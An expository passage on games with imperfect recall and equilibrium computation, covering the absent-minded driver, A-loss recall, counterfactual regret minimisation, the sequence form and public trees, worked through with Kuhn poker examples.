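The disagreement is about what the driver controls at a junction. None of the participants denies that 2/3 is the best probability to choose in the bar, and Piccione and Rubinstein themselves regard committing to that plan as the right rule of behaviour. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes that the driver only appears to be in danger of abandoning the plan.

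### Information sets mix the rules with the player's memory

When an information set contains two histories, the rules may have hidden the difference from the player, or the player may have forgotten it. Kuhn described perfect recall in terms of what a player is "allowed by the rules of the game to remember". Battigalli and Generoso object that rules cannot stop anyone from remembering. They propose a separation principle, under which a description of the rules should not depend on who plays.

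Their model therefore has two parts. The rules determine which messages each player receives during the game. A separate description of memory lists, for every sequence of a player's messages and actions, which sequences the player afterwards considers possible. Together, these give the information sets.

Chess shows how the messages can vary while the moves stay the same. In a friendly game, each player sees the latest move and the current position, but must memorise earlier moves. In a tournament or online, a public log lists every move, so a player with a poor memory loses no information. In blind chess, players hear only the latest move and must work out the position themselves.

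Different combinations of messages and memory can produce the same information sets. Take player 1 in Kuhn poker, who has checked and now faces a bet:

| Dealer's messages | Player 1's memory | Information sets for this decision |
|---|---|---|
| Each event once, as it happens | Everything | Three, with two histories each |
| The whole record, repeated at every turn | Latest message only | Three, with two histories each |
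| Each event once, as it happens | Latest message only | One, with six histories |

A classical game tree doesn't show the difference between the first two rows. Battigalli and Generoso prove that every set of information sets with perfect recall can arise in either way. They also prove that any information sets, including the driver's, can arise from some combination of messages and memory. The driver receives the message "You are at a crossing" at both junctions. Someone with a full memory would know at the second junction that the message had come twice, but the driver remembers only the latest message.

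The separation also lets us describe kinds of memory that information sets cannot represent. For instance, a player may confuse sequences that are similar enough, so that it confuses A with B and B with C, but not A with C. No division into separate sets describes what this player knows. In such cases, the best plan is also not guaranteed to pass Aumann and colleagues' test. Board's *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver* gives a counterexample and also shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less.

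A player may remember a decision after forgetting the reasons for it. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery but can still order it to fire. In Kuhn poker, player 1 loses nothing by forgetting its card if it remembers whether it decided to call or fold. It can make that decision while it still knows the card, because the only thing it learns afterwards is whether player 2 bets.

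### Why forgetful games are hard to solve

When a lone player has perfect recall, a program can find the best strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Finding a forgetful player's best plan is at least as hard as satisfiability, a standard hard problem. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause holds, where a clause is a condition such as "x is true or y is false". In the game version, chance picks a clause and shows it to the player, who names one of its variables. The player then forgets the clause, remembers only the variable, and sets it to true or false, winning if that makes the clause hold. A player who remembered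 the clause could always win, but a forgetful player must give each variable the same value whichever clause came up, and so can be sure of winning only if one assignment satisfies every clause. Finding the forgetful player's best plan therefore settles whether such an assignment exists.

The game in this example has no absent-mindedness and no opponent. For zero-sum games in which both players forget, Carminati and colleagues determine exactly how hard it is to find the best guarantee, provided that the games can be timed. For mixed strategies, a program with access to a solver for NP problems could find it in polynomial time. For behavioural strategies, the problem belongs to a class that is probably harder. Zheng and colleagues note that even deciding whether a behavioural equilibrium exists is hard.

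### When a player forgets only its own actions

Games with A-loss recall remain easy to solve for a single player, even though the player forgets some of what it did. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) define a game as having A-loss recall if, for any two histories in the same information set, the player's past actions are either identical or first differ where the player took different actions at the same earlier information set. The player may forget which action it chose, but it remembers where it acted and what it knew there.

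The player who chooses left or right twice in the guessing game has A-loss recall. The poker player who forgets its card does not, because its earlier checks came from three different information sets. *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* shows that mixed strategies make up for all the missing memory exactly when the player has A-loss recall. In the guessing game, a mixed strategy guarantees half a chip, as much as a player with perfect recall could, because a plan can preserve the player's own earlier choice. In Kuhn poker, a mixed strategy guarantees only −1/12, compared with −1/18 for a player who remembers its card, because a plan cannot preserve a card that chance has dealt.

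A lone player with A-loss recall is easy to handle because it needs only a pure plan, from which it can work out the actions it has forgotten. A program can therefore solve the game as though the player remembered everything. An opponent makes the problem harder because the player may need to randomise. According to Gimbert and colleagues, finding the best behavioural guarantee for a player with A-loss recall is NP-hard even against an opponent with perfect recall. If only the opponent has A-loss recall, finding this guarantee takes polynomial time.

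Gimbert and colleagues also turn other forgetful games into games with A-loss recall. In their running example, Alice and Bob are a team, and a fair die shows 0, 1 or 2. Alice chooses heads or tails, and then Bob does. They win if their sides match after an even number or differ after an odd one. In one version, Alice learns only whether the number is 2, and Bob learns nothing. When Bob acts, the team has forgotten what Alice knew, so it lacks A-loss recall. If Bob instead chooses before the roll, and Alice chooses afterwards without knowing his side, the strategies and payoffs are unchanged. The team now forgets only Bob's action, so it has A-loss recall. A program can recognise and solve one-player games that can be converted this way in polynomial time, which extends the class of games known to be easy beyond those with A-loss recall.

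Reordering is not enough if Bob sees Alice's side but not the die. One solution is for Bob to decide before the roll how he would answer heads and how he would answer tails. He then makes two decisions instead of one, so the tree grows. Gimbert and colleagues prove that every game without absent-mindedness has an equivalent game with A-loss recall, and they give an algorithm that finds the smallest one. The equivalent game can be exponentially larger than the original, as expected for an NP-hard problem.

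### Restoring perfect recall with a coordinator

Carminati and colleagues convert a forgetful player into one with perfect recall using a construction called the belief game. For a team, one can picture this new player as a coordinator who sees only what all the partners know but remembers every instruction given so far. In the poker partnership, the coordinator does not see the card, so at the opening move it gives an instruction for every possible card, such as "bet the Jack, check the Queen, bet the King". If the partner then checks, the coordinator knows that the card is the Queen and can tell the other partner to call.

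The coordinator forgets nothing, so any method for games with perfect recall can solve the belief game. The difficulty is the number of possible instructions. Three cards with two actions each allow eight opening instructions, and thirteen cards allow 8,192. Carminati and colleagues reduce the repetition by storing each of the coordinator's possible beliefs once, even if several sequences of instructions lead to it. The size of the result is then at most proportional to

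|H| × (b + 1)^(k + 1),

where |H| is the number of histories in the original game, b is the largest number of actions at any decision, and k measures how much information the partners do not share. In their experiments, the method was much faster than earlier ones when k was small. It cannot avoid some growth with b. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm has a running time that depends only on k and a polynomial in |H|.

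Zheng and colleagues work with behavioural strategies and also allow absent-mindedness. They use the fact that a player's expected payoff is always a polynomial in its action probabilities. To prove that a certain payoff is the highest possible, their method writes the gap below it in terms of squares, which are never negative. For the driver, the proof is one line:

4/3 − (4p − 3p²) = 3(p − 2/3)².

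The right side is zero at p = 2/3 and positive for every other p, so the highest expected payoff is 4/3, reached only there. Larger games need longer expressions, which a computer searches for in stages, allowing higher powers at each stage. For almost every one-player game, this search reaches the exact answer after finitely many stages. A version for several players either converges to a behavioural equilibrium or proves that none exists. The final stages can still require a great deal of computation.

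### How much memory is worth

*The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by its payoff without it. Perfect recall here restores only what the player once knew or did. The absent-minded driver would earn 4 instead of 4/3, so the value of recall is 3.

The ratio of the payoff with memory to the payoff without it has no upper limit. On a road with ten identical junctions where only the tenth exit has a payoff, a forgetful driver does best by continuing with probability 9/10 at each junction. He then takes the right exit on about 3.9% of trips, so memory would multiply his payoff by about 26. For a lone player who plays optimally, Berker and colleagues attribute the whole loss to absent-mindedness and chance moves. In a game with neither, the player loses nothing by forgetting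 its own choices, because it can follow a pure plan.

In games with more than one player, better memory can hurt everyone. In an example from Berker and colleagues, Alice can let an investment program called Bobble handle her money after a free trial. If Bobble cheats during the trial, the game ends and Alice gets a small compensation. If it cheats afterwards, it keeps her money. If Bobble cannot remember whether the trial is over, its best strategy is to stay honest throughout, because an attempt to cheat would probably come during the trial. Alice therefore trusts it, and both gain. With perfect recall, Bobble would behave during the trial and steal afterwards. Alice foresees this and declines, so both end up with less.

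Schlegel and Sun study players who can commit to forgetting. A buyer of secret information wants to inspect it before paying, but has no reason to pay after inspecting it. If the buyer can make a binding promise to forget the information unless it buys, the seller can safely reveal it. People cannot prove that they have forgotten something, but a program running on secure hardware could show outsiders which code it is executing, including the step that deletes the information. Such hardware has known weaknesses, however.

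## Reach probabilities and how they are used to evaluate play

Whether player 2 should call a bet with the Queen depends on how often the bet comes from a Jack and how often from a King. Both frequencies can be computed from reach probabilities, the probabilities that play arrives at particular histories. The proof of Kuhn's theorem split each one into a factor from the player and a factor from everyone else. Beliefs and values can be computed using the same split, and the main methods for solving games with imperfect information depend on it.

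The examples use one equilibrium from Kuhn's family. At the opening move, player 1 always bets the King, bets the Jack one time in three and always checks the Queen. If player 1 checks and player 2 bets, player 1 folds the Jack and calls with the Queen two times in three. Player 2 plays its only equilibrium strategy, bluffing with the Jack one time in three after a check and calling a bet with the Queen one time in three.

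### One factor for each player

Let P₀(h) be the product of the probabilities of all chance moves in history h, and let P₁(h) and P₂(h) be the products of the probabilities of each player's actions in it. Since everyone randomises independently, the reach probability of h is

P(h) = P₀(h) × P₁(h) × P₂(h).

In "QJ, check, bet, call", chance contributes 1/6, player 1 contributes 1 for the check and 2/3 for the call, and player 2 contributes 1/3 for the bluff, so the reach probability is 1/27. Player 1's expected payoff is the sum of each terminal history's reach probability times its payoff, which over all thirty histories is −1/18.

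The factor Pᵢ(h) is player i's own reach. The product of the other factors, including chance's, is the counterfactual reach P₋ᵢ(h), the probability that play would arrive at h if player i always took the actions that lead there.

The reach probability of an information state is the sum of the reach probabilities of the histories in its information set. Suppose player 1 holds the Jack, has checked and now faces a bet. After a check, player 2 always bets with the King and never with the Queen, so "JK, check, bet" has counterfactual reach 1/6 and "JQ, check, bet" has counterfactual reach 0. Player 1's own reach is 2/3, the probability of checking with the Jack, so the state's total reach is 2/3 × (1/6 + 0) = 1/9.

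### Why a player's own choices drop out of its beliefs

A belief gives the probability of each history in an information set, given that play has reached the set. By Bayes' rule, this probability for a history h is its reach probability P(h) divided by the sum of P(h′) over all histories h′ in the set.

Under perfect recall, the player has made the same choices at the same information states in all these histories, so its own reach is the same number for each of them. That number appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels:

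P(h | s) = P₋ᵢ(h) / P₋ᵢ(s).

A player's belief therefore depends on how the others play, but not on its own strategy.

When player 2 holds the Queen and faces a bet, two histories are possible. "JQ, bet" has counterfactual reach 1/6 × 1/3 = 1/18, and "KQ, bet" has 1/6 × 1 = 3/18. The total is 2/9, so player 2 believes that player 1 holds the Jack with probability 1/4 and the King with probability 3/4. Calling has an expected payoff of 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 2 = −1, and folding also loses one chip. Player 2 is therefore indifferent and can call with any probability without lowering its expected payoff.

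The cancellation fails without perfect recall. If player 1 forgets its card after checking, six histories share one information set, and player 1's own reach is 2/3 in those with the Jack, 1 in those with the Queen and 0 in those with the King. Player 1 then has to take its own opening strategy into account to work out how likely it is to hold each card. The full reach probabilities give 1/3 for the Jack and 2/3 for the Queen, while the counterfactual reaches alone would give 3/8 for the Jack, 1/2 for the Queen and 1/8 for the King.

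### Values and counterfactual values

The value V(s) of an information state s is the average expected payoff of its histories, weighted by the belief. The value V(s, a) of an action a is the same average if the player takes a at s and everyone follows their strategies afterwards. The counterfactual value of s is P₋ᵢ(s) × V(s), where P₋ᵢ(s) is the counterfactual reach.

| Player 2's card and player 1's action | Counterfactual reach | Belief about player 1's card | Value to player 2 | Counterfactual value |
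|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, check | 1/6 | Queen | −1 | −1/6 |
| Jack, bet | 1/6 | King | −1 | −1/6 |
| Queen, check | 1/9 | Jack | +1 | +1/9 |
| Queen, bet | 2/9 | Jack 1/4, King 3/4 | −1 | −2/9 |
| King, check | 5/18 | Jack 2/5, Queen 3/5 | +7/5 | +7/18 |
| King, bet | 1/18 | Jack | +2 | +1/9 |

The last column adds up to 1/18, player 2's expected payoff in the whole game. Values cannot be added this way, because some states occur more often than others.

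The terminology varies. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, defines "counterfactual utility" without the weight and multiplies by the counterfactual reach in a later step. Kovařík and colleagues include the weight in the counterfactual value, as the table does.

### When Bayes' rule gives no answer

In this equilibrium, player 1 never checks the King, so the state "King, after a check and a bet" has reach probability zero. Bayes' rule in its usual form would divide zero by zero, but the counterfactual reach is still positive. Player 2 bluffs with the Jack a third of the time and never bets the Queen, so the counterfactual reach is 1/18 for the history where player 2 has the Jack and 0 for the one where it has the Queen. If player 1 checks the King by mistake and then faces a bet, it can conclude that player 2 has the Jack.

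The formula fails only where the counterfactual reach is also zero. In the equilibrium where player 1 always checks, for example, every state in which player 2 faces a bet has counterfactual reach zero, so the equilibrium strategies do not determine what player 2 with the Queen should believe about an unexpected bet.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, made beliefs part of the solution. Their solution is an assessment, which consists of a strategy for each player and a belief at every information set, including those that play never reaches. An assessment is a sequential equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

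- Sequential rationality: at every information set, the player's strategy is optimal for the rest of the game, given its belief and the others' strategies.
- Consistency: the assessment is the limit of a sequence of assessments in which every action has positive probability and all beliefs follow from Bayes' rule.

To find possible beliefs after the unexpected bet, suppose player 1 bets the Jack with a small probability ε and the King with probability 3ε. Player 2's belief in the Jack is then 1/4 for every such ε, and therefore also in the limit as ε goes to 0. If player 1 instead bets both cards with probability ε, the belief is 1/2. Other ratios can give any belief between 0 and 1, so consistency alone does not determine the belief. If b is the probability of the Jack, calling has an expected payoff of 2b − 2(1 − b) = 4b − 2, and folding has a payoff of −1. Player 2 calls with probability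 1/3, which is optimal only if these payoffs are equal, so b must be 1/4.

In Kuhn poker the extra conditions do not change how player 2 plays. If player 2 called unexpected bets with the Queen more than a third of the time, player 1 would gain by betting the King, and if player 2 called less often, player 1 would gain by betting the Jack.

Miltersen and Sørensen describe a game called Guess-the-Ace in *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games*. A dealer shuffles 52 cards, and player 1 may either end the game or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card is the ace of spades. Player 1 never gains by making the offer, so any guess by player 2 is part of some Nash equilibrium. A standard solver returned an equilibrium in which player 2 guesses that the card is the ace of spades. Sequential equilibrium excludes this guess because player 1 has not seen the card.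 An accidental offer is therefore equally likely whatever the card is, and player 2 must assign probability 1/52 to the ace of spades.

Defining beliefs as limits makes it hard to see which beliefs qualify. *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* (Kreps and Ramey, 1987) showed that some consistent beliefs cannot be explained by any alternative strategies that would have led play to the information set, contrary to what Kreps and Wilson had claimed.

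### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is a strategy that earns the highest possible expected payoff against fixed strategies of the other players. A program can find one without listing the player's plans:

1. Go down the tree and compute the counterfactual reach of every history. This needs only the chance probabilities and the opponents' strategies.
2. Multiply the payoff at each terminal history by its counterfactual reach.
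3. Go back up the tree. At each of the player's information states, add up the results for each action over all histories in the information set, and keep the action with the highest total. Everywhere else, simply add.

The program has to add before it chooses. If it chose the best action separately at each history, it would commit strategy fusion.

A player 2 that uses perfect-information Monte Carlo sampling never bluffs with the Jack and always calls a bet with the Queen. The table shows player 1's counterfactual value for each opening move against this opponent, assuming player 1 makes the best choice if it faces a bet later.

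| Player 1's card | Check | Bet | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/3 | −2/3 | Check |
| Queen | 0 | −1/6 | Check |
| King | +1/3 | +1/2 | Bet |

With the Queen, for example, player 1 wins a chip from the Jack by checking. Against the King, player 1 checks, faces a bet and loses a chip by folding, which is safe because this opponent never bluffs, so the two cases cancel. The best entries add up to −1/3 + 0 + 1/2 = 1/6, which matches the loss of 0.166 chips per hand that Long and colleagues reported for sampling in the second seat.

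In a two-person zero-sum game, the exploitability of a strategy is the difference between the value of the game and what the strategy earns against a best response. An equilibrium strategy has exploitability zero. Here the value of the game to Player 2 is 1/18, but Player 2's strategy loses 1/6 against a best response, so its exploitability is 2/9.

To judge a pair of strategies, one can add player 1's best-response payoff against player 2's strategy to player 2's best-response payoff against player 1's strategy. In a zero-sum game, this equals the sum of the two exploitabilities, so that sum can be calculated without knowing the value of the game. When both players use sampling, the sum is 0.166 + 0.083, or about a quarter of a chip.

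Exploitability measures the worst case, which may differ greatly from results against ordinary opponents. It is also hard to compute in large games. Zinkevich and colleagues could not compute it for full-size poker at the time, so they measured it in a simplified game that treats similar hands as identical. They note that an opponent who distinguishes those hands may be able to win more.

### Counterfactual regret minimisation

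Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), introduced by Zinkevich and colleagues, finds an approximate equilibrium by repeated self-play. A player's regret after T rounds is what the best single strategy would have earned against the opponent's past strategies, minus what the player actually earned. Dividing by T gives the average regret.

In a two-person zero-sum game, if both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. If each player's average regret is at most ε, player 1's best response to player 2's average strategy earns at most ε more than player 1 earned on average during the rounds, and the same holds for player 2. The players' average payoffs add up to zero, so the two best-response payoffs add up to at most 2ε. Neither player can therefore gain more than 2ε by switching from their average strategy while the other player keeps theirs.

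The difficulty is that a player has too many strategies to track a regret for each. CFR keeps a separate regret for each action at each information state:

R(s, a) = (1/T) × Σ P₋ᵢ(s) × (V(s, a) − V(s)),

where the sum runs over the rounds and each round uses the strategies of that round. In the next round, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions with negative regret. If no action has positive regret, it chooses uniformly. This rule is called regret matching.

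The table follows player 1's opening move with the Jack, starting from a round in which both players choose uniformly at every information state. It gives total regrets; dividing them by T would not change their proportions.

| Round | Probability of betting the Jack | Counterfactual value of betting | Counterfactual value of checking | Total regret for betting | Total regret for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
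| 1 | 1/2 | −1/6 | −5/12 | +1/8 | −1/8 |
| 2 | 1 | −2/3 | −1/3 | +1/8 | +5/24 |
| 3 | 3/8 | | | | |

In the first round, player 2 folds half of its Queens and Kings, so bluffing looks good. By the second round, player 2 has learnt to call with both cards, so every bluff loses two chips. The regrets for betting and checking are then in the ratio 3 to 5, so player 1 bets the Jack with probability 3/8 in the third round.

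The strategies in single rounds may keep circling around the equilibrium while their average converges to it. Garrido-Merchán ran regret matching against itself in rock-paper-scissors. The strategies cycled from round to round, but after 20,000 rounds their average was (0.334, 0.329, 0.337), with an exploitability of 0.014.

### The regret bound

Zinkevich and colleagues prove that a player's average regret is at most the sum of the highest positive regrets at its information states. Regret matching keeps each of these small, which gives

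average regret ≤ Δ × |S| × √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the player's highest and lowest payoffs, |S| is the number of information states at which it acts, and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them. In Kuhn poker these are 4, 6 and 2, so the bound is about 34/√T. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 would take 11.5 million rounds.

Actual convergence can be much faster than the general bound implies. Zinkevich and colleagues ran CFR on a simplified form of two-player limit Texas hold'em with 1.65 × 10¹² histories and 57 million information sets. After two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days on four processors, the exploitability within the simplified game was 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand. By comparison, a player who always folds loses 750 thousandths per hand. The general bound for a run of this size is hundreds of times larger than the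 whole range of payoffs, so it guarantees nothing. Zinkevich and colleagues also derive a tighter bound for poker that does not grow with the number of card groups.

This version draws one deal at random in each round. Information states that do not fit the deal have counterfactual reach zero and need no update, which leaves only 6,378 to visit.

A later variant, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero after each round and gives later rounds more weight in the average. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the program Cepheus used it in 2015 to essentially solve the full game of two-player limit hold'em, with an exploitability below a thousandth of a big blind per game.

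The original error bound is proportional to 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (2025) proves that certain versions of CFR achieve an error proportional to 1/T, so ten times as many rounds are enough. The proof applies to two-person zero-sum games with an equilibrium that reaches every decision point. In one such equilibrium of Kuhn poker, player 1 bets with half its Kings and a sixth of its Jacks.

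### Why the weight leaves out the player's own reach

If the regret at a state were weighted by how often play actually reaches it, a player who avoids the state would never learn how to play it, even if good play there would make the state worth reaching.

Suppose player 2 folds to every bet and bets after every check. Player 1 always bets the King, winning one chip, and would fold if it ever checked and faced a bet. Checking and then calling would win two chips, but at the opening move checking has a lower value than betting, because player 1 would then fold and lose a chip. The mistake is at the second decision, where player 1's own reach is zero because it never checks. If regret were weighted by own reach, calling would accumulate no regret there, and player 1 would keep betting the King forever. CFR instead weights regret by the state's counterfactual reach, which is 1/3, so each iteration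 adds 1/3 × (2 − (−1)) = 1 to the regret for calling. Once player 1 has learnt to call, checking has a higher value than betting.

An exact formula lies behind this. If player i changes from an old strategy to a new one while the others stay the same, its expected payoff changes by

Σ Pᵢ(s) × P₋ᵢ(s) × (V(s, new) − V(s)),

where the sum runs over the player's information states, Pᵢ(s) is its own reach under the new strategy, and V(s, new) is the value of following the new strategy at s and the old one afterwards. For the King, the opening move contributes 1/3 × (−1 − 1) = −2/3 and the second decision contributes +1. The total is +1/3, which is correct, since the payoff rises by one chip in the third of hands where player 1 holds the King.

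The relevant own reach is therefore that of the strategy the player is compared with. *Lecture Note 6* (Kroer, 2022) bounds regret by the maximum, over all such strategies, of the sum of local regrets weighted by own reach. The best strategy isn't known in advance, but its own reach is never more than 1, so keeping every local regret small is enough to keep the overall regret small.

The weight should include the factors of chance and the opponent, because they change what is at stake at a state from round to round and the player cannot influence them.

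When CFR averages a player's strategies at an information state, it weights each round by the player's own reach in that round. In the example that starts from uniform play, player 1 checks the Jack with probabilities 1/2, 0 and 5/8 in the first three rounds, and folds to a bet after checking with probabilities 1/2, 1 and 1. The second round has no weight, so the average probability of folding is (1/2 × 1/2 + 5/8 × 1) / (1/2 + 5/8) = 7/9. The same division gives the behavioural strategy for a player who picks one of the three rounds at random and plays that round's strategy throughout the game, which is a mixed strategy.

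### The sequence form

CFR approaches an equilibrium step by step. With the sequence form, a program can compute one exactly by linear programming, which maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear constraints.

A sequence is a list of a player's own actions together with the information states where it takes them, such as "check the Jack, then fold". A realisation plan x assigns to each sequence the product of the probabilities of its actions, which is the player's own reach after the last of them. The empty sequence has weight 1. At every information state, the weights of the sequences that continue from it must add up to the weight of the sequence that led there. For player 1's Jack, the constraints are

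x(bet) + x(check) = 1

x(check, fold) + x(check, call) = x(check).

In the equilibrium used above, the four weights are 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 and 0. Any non-negative weights that meet the constraints correspond to at least one behavioural strategy. Dividing each weight by the weight of the player's preceding sequence of actions recovers the action probabilities.

Each player in Kuhn poker has two actions at each of six information states, which gives 12 sequences, or 13 with the empty one. Garrido-Merchán compares these 13 variables, one for each sequence, with the player's 64 pure strategies. With thirteen cards instead of three, the number of variables rises only to 53.

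The expected payoff is x^T A y, where y is player 2's realisation plan. Each entry of the matrix A corresponds to a pair of sequences, one for each player, and is the sum of the payoff times the chance probability over the terminal histories where those two sequences come last. The entry for "bet the Jack" and "call with the Queen" is 1/6 × (−2) = −1/3. Only 30 of the 169 entries can be nonzero, one for each terminal history. For a fixed y, the payoff is linear in x, whereas it is not generally linear in player 1's behavioural probabilities.

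Player 2 looks for the plan y that makes player 1's best-response payoff as small as possible. The program adds a variable u for each of player 1's information states and requires it to be at least as large as the counterfactual value of every action there. For the King, the requirements are

u(after a check and a bet) ≥ the value of folding, and ≥ the value of calling

u(opening) ≥ the value of betting, and ≥ the value of "check, check" + u(after a check and a bet).

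These inequalities are the upward pass of the best-response calculation. All the values in them are linear in y, so the program can minimise the sum of the three opening variables over y and u together. At the solution, the opening variables are −1/3 for the Jack, −1/9 for the Queen and 7/18 for the King, which add up to −1/18.

Garrido-Merchán traces the method to Koller and Megiddo, who showed in 1992 that such games can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the tree, and to von Stengel, who developed the sequence form for computation in 1996. Miltersen and Sørensen note that Romanovskii had found the representation much earlier.

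Realisation plans also simplify the averaging in CFR. *Solving Large Extensive-Form Games with Strategy Constraints* (2018) notes that averaging a player's strategies, weighted by that player's own reach probabilities, is equivalent to taking the ordinary average of the realisation plans.

### Computing good play at unreached states

Like a mixed strategy, a realisation plan does not determine how a player behaves at states that the player's own earlier choices rule out. A solution to the linear program may also include poor actions at states that the opponent never allows, as in Guess-the-Ace.

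Miltersen and Sørensen fix this by requiring every information set to have an own reach of at least ε^d, where d is the number of actions the player has taken before it, so that every state has some weight in the optimization. They solve the program with ε as a symbol rather than a number, then let ε go to zero. The result is a sequential equilibrium, and they prove that it can be found in polynomial time for two-person zero-sum games with perfect recall.

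Their solution also avoids a fault that sequential equilibrium allows. They add a single raise to Kuhn poker and examine an equilibrium in which player 1 checks the highest card. When player 2 then bluffs with the lowest card, player 1 calls instead of raising, because a raise gains nothing if a sensible opponent would never call it. But raising is never worse than calling, and it wins more if player 2 makes the further mistake of calling the raise. Their method selects the raise because it never returns a strategy if another strategy does at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

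In *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026) adapt CFR to compute a related solution, perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in games that are not zero-sum. They use Giacomo Bonanno's definition, which keeps sequential rationality, requires Bayes' rule wherever play arrives with positive probability, and replaces the limits with a ranking of histories by plausibility. An action with positive probability leads to a history as plausible as the one before it, and any other action leads to a less plausible one. At each information set, exactly the most plausible histories receive positive belief.

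Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, differs from ordinary CFR in two ways:

- It computes regrets from the player's belief at each state and drops both reach weights, the counterfactual reach in the regrets and the own reach in the average. A state that play hardly ever reaches then counts as much as any other.
- It updates the beliefs after every round. Where play can arrive, it uses Bayes' rule. Elsewhere, it divides the belief equally among the most plausible histories.

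Bonanno's definition allows beliefs other than equal division. When player 1 always checks in Kuhn poker, a player 2 with the Queen must assign probability 1/4 to player 1 having the Jack for calling one time in three to be optimal, and equal division cannot produce that belief.

Konicki and colleagues prove that PBE-CFR converges in two-person zero-sum games. They tested it on about 2,000 non-zero-sum games derived from a card game in which player 2 sees player 1's action but neither player sees a random event. For each solution, they recorded the most a player could gain by changing its action at any one information set.

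| Rounds | Smaller games | Larger games |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These errors are small compared with payoffs of around 10. But running ten times as many rounds reduced them by only 30% and 15%, whereas an error proportional to 1/√T would have fallen by 68%. The convergence proof does not cover these games. Running times were usually longer than those of ordinary CFR, but of the same order of magnitude.

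Konicki and colleagues also used the algorithm to build simplified models of larger games. At each step, a solver picks the strategies that the next version of the model should respond to. In a version of the card game, perfect Bayesian equilibria mostly led to more accurate models than the Nash equilibria from ordinary CFR. In a bargaining game, there was no clear difference. They suggest this is because most information sets in the bargaining models contained a single history, so the player had nothing to form a belief about.

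## Public observations and the tree of public states

CFR and the sequence form both work on a whole game at once. Solving a large game in parts requires cutting its tree without separating histories that some player cannot tell apart. Public observations, which every player sees and knows the others see, show where such cuts are possible.

### The public tree

A public state is the sequence of public observations so far. In Kuhn poker, it is what a spectator who sees neither hand would know. Each new public observation adds one entry to the sequence, so the public states form a tree, called the public tree.

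Every information state determines its public state, because deleting the player's private history from it leaves exactly the public observations. Two histories that give a player the same information state therefore have the same public state. Kovařík and colleagues call the set of all histories that share a public state a public set. For each player, a public set is a union of that player's information sets.

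The public tree of Kuhn poker starts at the undealt pack, which has one successor, "cards dealt", where player 1 checks or bets. If player 1 bets, player 2 either folds, which ends the hand, or calls, and the players then show one of six possible pairs of cards. If player 1 checks, player 2 either checks, which also leads to one of six pairs, or bets, and player 1 then folds or calls.

Player 1's tree of information states divides earlier than the public tree, into three branches at the deal. Each branch has the same betting as the public tree and differs from it only when the players show their cards. The Queen's branch, for example, contains only the two pairs in which player 1 has the Queen.

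| Point in the hand | Histories | Player 1's information states | Public states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the deal | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| After player 1's first action | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| After a check and a bet | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| After a fold | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| After the players show their cards | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 55 | 37 | 25 |

Some observations reach several players but not all of them. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, for example, everyone except the player holding a card can see it. Kovařík and colleagues note that one can extend their model to such cases by giving each group of players its own observations.

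### Public information and common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge if all players know it, all know that they all know it, and so on without end. A public observation creates common knowledge, as when someone speaks aloud to the group or puts a card face up on the table.

Players can also have common knowledge of something that nobody has announced publicly. Suppose the dealer in Kuhn poker whispers each check or bet to the two players separately, and both know that the dealer always does this. The betting is still common knowledge, because each player can work out what the other has heard. But it is no longer a public observation, and the public tree becomes a single path that records only how many steps have passed.

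Two people can know the same thing without it being common knowledge. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, a traveller knows that a friend would be happy to pick them up from the airport, and the friend knows that the traveller would appreciate it. Unless they have talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi.

To find out what is common knowledge at a history, one can link every two histories that some player cannot tell apart, and then collect all the histories that a chain of links can reach. After the deal in Kuhn poker, the links form a ring:

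QJ – QK – JK – JQ – KQ – KJ – QJ.

Player 1 cannot tell QJ from QK, player 2 cannot tell QK from JK, and so on around the ring. If the deal is QJ, both players know that it is not JQ, and both know that they both know this. Adding a third "both know" makes the statement false, because JQ is three links away from QJ. Player 1 thinks player 2 may have the King. If player 2 had the King, he would think player 1 may have the Jack, and if player 1 had the Jack, he would think player 2 may have the Queen.

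The ring contains all six deals, so the common-knowledge set is the same as the public set. A public set can also be larger than a common-knowledge set. If the dealer whispers, the twelve histories after player 1's first action share one public state, although both players know whether player 1 checked or bet. These histories form two separate rings, one for each action.

Following the links can take a lot of work even when every information set is small. In *Subgame solving without common knowledge*, Zhang and Sandholm (2021) give an example in which chance draws a number n from 1 to N. Player 1 learns n/2 rounded down, and player 2 learns (n + 1)/2 rounded down. If N is 100 and n is 50, player 1 knows that the number is 50 or 51, and player 2 knows that it is 49 or 50. Yet the links connect all 100 numbers, so the players' only common knowledge about n is its range.

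Solinas and colleagues showed in 2023 that problems of this kind are intractable in the worst case, according to Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025). Public observations, by contrast, are usually part of a game's description, since the rules determine which cards lie face up and which moves everyone sees. Kovařík and colleagues therefore recommend dividing games by public information, even though it may be only part of what is common knowledge.

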